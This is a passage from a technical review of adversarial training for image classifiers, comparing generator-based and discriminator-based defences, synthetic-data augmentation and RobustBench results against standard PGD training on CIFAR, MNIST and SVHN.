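$$\max_G \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x+G(x)), y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

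Training lowers the classifier's loss on the generator's attacks, but its robustness depends on its loss on the strongest allowed attacks. PGD doesn't find the strongest attacks exactly either, but it can get much closer than the generator.

The gap can become very large if the generator settles on a few patterns. Suppose it adds faint stripes to every image because they fool the classifier on most of them. Once the classifier learns to ignore stripes, the generator switches to spots. The classifier then learns to ignore spots, but may become vulnerable to stripes again. The training loss is low at the end of each cycle, but PGD could still find many other perturbations that work. This is a realistic concern because LTP's generator put nearly the same circular texture on every image, even though its surrogate never changed. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* warns that a generator that sees the image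 or its gradient may overfit to one subtle perturbation, especially when it is trained only to raise the classifier's cross-entropy.

### The Generative Adversarial Trainer

Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, had already tried a version of this game without a discriminator. Their generator doesn't receive the image. It receives $\Delta$, the gradient of the correct label's probability with respect to the image, and turns that into a perturbation. If $F(x)_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y$, the generator minimises

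$$F(x + G(\Delta))_y + c_g \|G(\Delta)\|_2^2,$$

and the classifier minimises the average of its losses on the original and the attacked image. The two networks take turns, one step each. The constant $c_g$ needs careful tuning, because a low value gives enormous perturbations and a high value gives none at all.

The fast gradient method starts from the same gradient but gives every image a perturbation of the same size. Lee and colleagues argue that this is wasteful, since a tiny change fools the classifier on some images and even a large one fails on others. Their generator can adjust the size to the image. It also produced stronger attacks on an undefended network than the fast gradient method did when perturbations were small.

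The main numerical results are for clean images. The table shows test accuracy averaged over 50 training runs:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.5% | 44.3% |
| Dropout | 78.5% | 46.3% |
| Fast gradient, L∞ | 78.1% | 45.2% |
| Generative Adversarial Trainer | 80.3% | 50.4% |

These are good gains, but Lee and colleagues deliberately used a small network, which has more room to improve than a larger one. Adversarial training with PGD usually lowers clean accuracy, so the rise here may also mean the generator's perturbations were fairly mild.

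The evidence on robustness is much weaker. Lee and colleagues tested their classifier only against the fast gradient method, a one-step attack, with an L2 limit. They computed the attacks from the classifier's own gradients and then from another network's. Their classifier resisted these attacks better than one trained on fast gradient attacks, but resistance to one-step attacks can be very misleading. In one of the Defense-GAN experiments, training on FGSM images protected a classifier against FGSM but not against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

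Training with this method also took three to four times as long as with the fast gradient method, partly because the generator needs a new gradient for every image. Fast gradient training uses about two backward passes per batch, so this is roughly as long as training with five to seven steps of PGD.

### GanDef

Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019), in *GanDef*, kept a discriminator and left out the generator. PGD makes the attacked images. The discriminator looks at the classifier's raw class scores $z$ and guesses whether the input was clean or attacked, which the variable $s$ records. The objective is

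$$\min_C \max_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_C(z \mid x)\big] - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_D(s \mid z)\big].$$

The first term is the classifier's ordinary loss, and the second rewards the classifier $C$ for producing scores on which the discriminator $D$ does no better than chance. When $\gamma = 0$, the objective reduces to adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images.

Liu and colleagues prove that the classifier in the ideal solution can withstand adversarial examples because its scores don't reveal whether an input was attacked. The proof also requires the classifier to be optimal, and the guarantee depends mostly on that requirement. An attack that made the classifier read every 3 as an 8 and every 8 as a 3 could leave the overall distribution of scores unchanged. The discriminator would then detect nothing, even though the classifier would misclassify all of those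 digits.

In practice, the first version's accuracy fluctuated badly during training. Liu and colleagues fixed this by applying the classifier's penalty only to attacked images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255:

| Test images | PGD training, attacked images only | PGD training, mixed images | GanDef | GanDef-Comb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.1% | 83.7% | 84.1% | 64.0% |
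| FGSM | 56.2% | 52.2% | 54.1% | 87.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 51.5% | 47.1% | 49.2% | 80.4% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 48.3% | 43.5% | 45.6% | 73.6% |

GanDef did about two points better under attack than PGD training on the same mixture, so the discriminator probably helped a little. Training on attacked images alone, with no discriminator, did better still under attack but two points worse on clean images. On MNIST, GanDef scored 93.6% against 80 steps of PGD, slightly below both kinds of PGD training.

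GanDef-Comb keeps the discriminator after training and uses it to flag attacked images, so a flagged attack appears to count as a success in its scores. It also raises many false alarms, which explains the 20-point drop on clean images. Liu and colleagues calculate that it performs better overall when more than 41.7% of inputs are attacks. That calculation assumes that attackers ignore the discriminator, as they did in these tests, where the attacks maximised only the classifier's loss. An adaptive attack would try to fool both networks at once, and the 73.6% score is little evidence of how well GanDef-Comb would resist one.

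### Perturbations from random noise

*Robustness-via-Synthesis* goes back to a learned attacker but gives it neither the image nor a gradient. Its generator turns 640 random numbers into a perturbation, and its aim also ignores labels. It tries to maximise the distance between the features that the classifier computes for a batch of $n$ clean images and for their attacked versions:

$$\mathcal{D} = \min_T \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} T_{ij}\, \big\|h(x_i) - h(x_j + \delta_j)\big\|_2^2.$$

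Here $h$ gives the features, and $T$ is an optimal transport plan, which moves one set of features onto the other with the least total movement. The classifier minimises its cross-entropy on the attacked images plus the same distance $\mathcal{D}$, so it learns to give clean and attacked images similar features.

The paper compares its CIFAR-10 results with those of PGD training and two earlier learned attackers, L2L and L2L-DA. Both attackers can take the image's gradient as input along with the image. The limit is again 8/255. A dash marks a missing result.

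| Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.9% | 45.3% | 46.5% |
| L2L | 85.4% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 57.1% |
| L2L-DA | 78.9% | – | 38.4% | 37.8% |
| *Robustness-via-Synthesis* | 94.2% | 57.5% | 48.6% | 27.5% |

*Robustness-via-Synthesis* claims better robustness than PGD training, but its figures for CIFAR-10 don't support this. A classifier's robustness is its accuracy under the strongest attack, which was 27.5% for this method and 45.3% for PGD training. The method's accuracy also kept falling as the attacks got longer, from 69.0% with seven steps of PGD to 48.6% with 100, while the PGD-trained network lost only about four points. The shorter attacks evidently missed perturbations that existed, and even 100 steps may not have been enough. The tests included neither AutoAttack nor an attack designed for this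 defence.

The method did better on the other two datasets. Its worst result was 38.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 22.4% for PGD training, and 46.3% on SVHN, compared with 40.4%.

In an ablation, the generated attacks achieved little by themselves. When the classifier trained on them without the extra distance term, its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 24.6% on CIFAR-10 and 6.7% on SVHN. Adding the term raised these to 57.5% and 60.5%. Most of the apparent robustness therefore depended on this constraint on the classifier's features, which doesn't require a generator and could be combined with PGD.

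### Training with the overpowered attack

Jalal and colleagues trained classifiers on pairs from the overpowered attack, which searches a generative model for two similar images that the classifier labels differently. Their general objective is

$$\min_f \; \mu \max_{z, z'} L\big(f(G(z)), f(G(z'))\big) + (1-\mu)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x), y)\big],$$

where the two generated images must lie within $2\eta + 2\epsilon$ of each other. The attacker only has to search short latent vectors, and isn't restricted to the neighbourhoods of training images.

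On MNIST, they used the attack to supplement PGD training. They started with a PGD-trained network, found 50 pairs of images, and took one gradient step to bring the classifier's outputs on each pair closer together. Then they ran five more epochs of PGD training and repeated the cycle about ten times. The images came from a variational autoencoder, so this result didn't involve a GAN.

| L2 limit in the test | PGD training | TRADES | PGD plus overpowered attack |
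|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.9% | 91.9% | 96.3% |
| 2.5 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 95.2% |

The main reported improvement, from 91.88% to 96.26%, is over TRADES, a variant of adversarial training and the best method then available. Compared with the PGD training that Jalal and colleagues started from, the gain was about six points.

The generated pairs help, possibly because they aren't based on training images. PGD training eventually reached 100% robust accuracy on the training digits but stalled at about 90% on the test digits. The generated pairs may push the network out of the solution it has settled into.

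The results at the larger limit are harder to believe. All three networks were trained with a limit of 1.5, and two of them got much worse at 2.5, as one would expect. The third lost only one point. It may be that robust, or the roughly 500 generated pairs may have made its gradients less useful to PGD. Jalal and colleagues tested these networks only with PGD, using 40 or 100 steps, which can't distinguish the two explanations. A black-box attack could have helped.

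Beyond MNIST, the only evidence comes from a classifier that labels CelebA faces as male or female. The overpowered attack found pairs with different labels in 22% of attempts after training, compared with 57% of valid pairs before. This shows some resistance to the attack used in training. Jalal and colleagues don't report the classifier's robust accuracy on real test faces, so the results don't show whether it resists ordinary perturbations.

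Training on too many generated attacks can make a classifier worse. When Jalal and colleagues used too many pairs on MNIST, the classifier could overfit to flaws in the generated images and guess at random on real ones.

### Generating more training images

A generative model can also help with adversarial training by supplying extra images rather than attacks. The defender uses it to generate ordinary labelled images, such as cats and trucks, then attacks both these and the real training images with PGD or a similar method.

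Extra images help because adversarial training overfits badly. In a mild case, an MNIST network reached 100% accuracy on attacked training digits but 90% on attacked test digits. With more images, the classifier can't simply memorise how to resist attacks on each one. The extra images have to be varied and similar to the test images.

Diffusion models seem to generate more useful images for adversarial training than GANs do. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared images from three generative models on CIFAR-10. Only those from DDPM, an early diffusion model, stopped robust accuracy from declining late in training. The DDPM images were closer to the test set, while images from BigGAN, the only GAN tested, lacked diversity.

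In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), images from StyleGAN2 raised clean accuracy by up to 3.45 points, more than images from DDPM (2.05) or BigGAN (1.27). The case for diffusion models is based on robust accuracy, which DDPM images raised by 2.48 and 4.07 points in two of the paper's other experiments. A newer GAN might do better than those tested.

Synthetic images can replace extra real ones. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) reported 60.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 using DDPM images, slightly more than the 59.5% that Carmon and colleagues achieved in 2019 with additional real images.

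Researchers have since increased the number of images enormously. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, listed these classifiers first for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in April 2026:

| Dataset | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 million | 75.22% | 42.67% |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 real training images, so its leading classifier was trained on 6,000 synthetic images for each real one. The organisers also accept results from adaptive attacks, which *RobustBench* describes as a way to stop defences from being tuned to AutoAttack. MeanSparse scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack lowered its score to 73.10% and moved it to second place.

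*Robustness-via-Synthesis* used a smaller network and no extra images, yet its 38.3% on CIFAR-100 would be within five points of the current leader on the leaderboard, so AutoAttack would probably have reduced that figure considerably.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that adding synthetic images helps less when their quality is low. It also describes a scaling study in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images fool people too.

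*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations as a training signal, in addition to its generated images. For one CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 67.31% to 67.86% and clean accuracy from 92.44% to 93.17%. These gains are small, and the paper reports that increasing the amount of synthetic data is still important.

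### Why gradient attacks are still in use

Learned attacks haven't replaced gradient attacks in classifier training. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and the best classifiers now exceed 73% on a harder test. These classifiers use larger networks and far more training images, but they still train against perturbations computed from their own gradients.

The main reason is probably that a single pass through a generator makes too weak an attack. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* reports that an AdvGAN generator trained specifically against a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network reduced the network's accuracy from 87.3% to only 85.0%, while PGD with 100 steps reduced it to 45.3%. The AdvGAN code came from a third party and may not have been the best version, but the gap is large. A classifier trained only against such a generator could do very well in training and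 still be easy for PGD to fool.

L2L is the best counterexample, since it beat PGD training by nearly seven points against a 100-step PGD attack. If that lead held up under AutoAttack, learned attackers would be worth reconsidering. But L2L's stronger versions take the classifier's gradient as an input, so they learn to use gradients better but still have to compute them.
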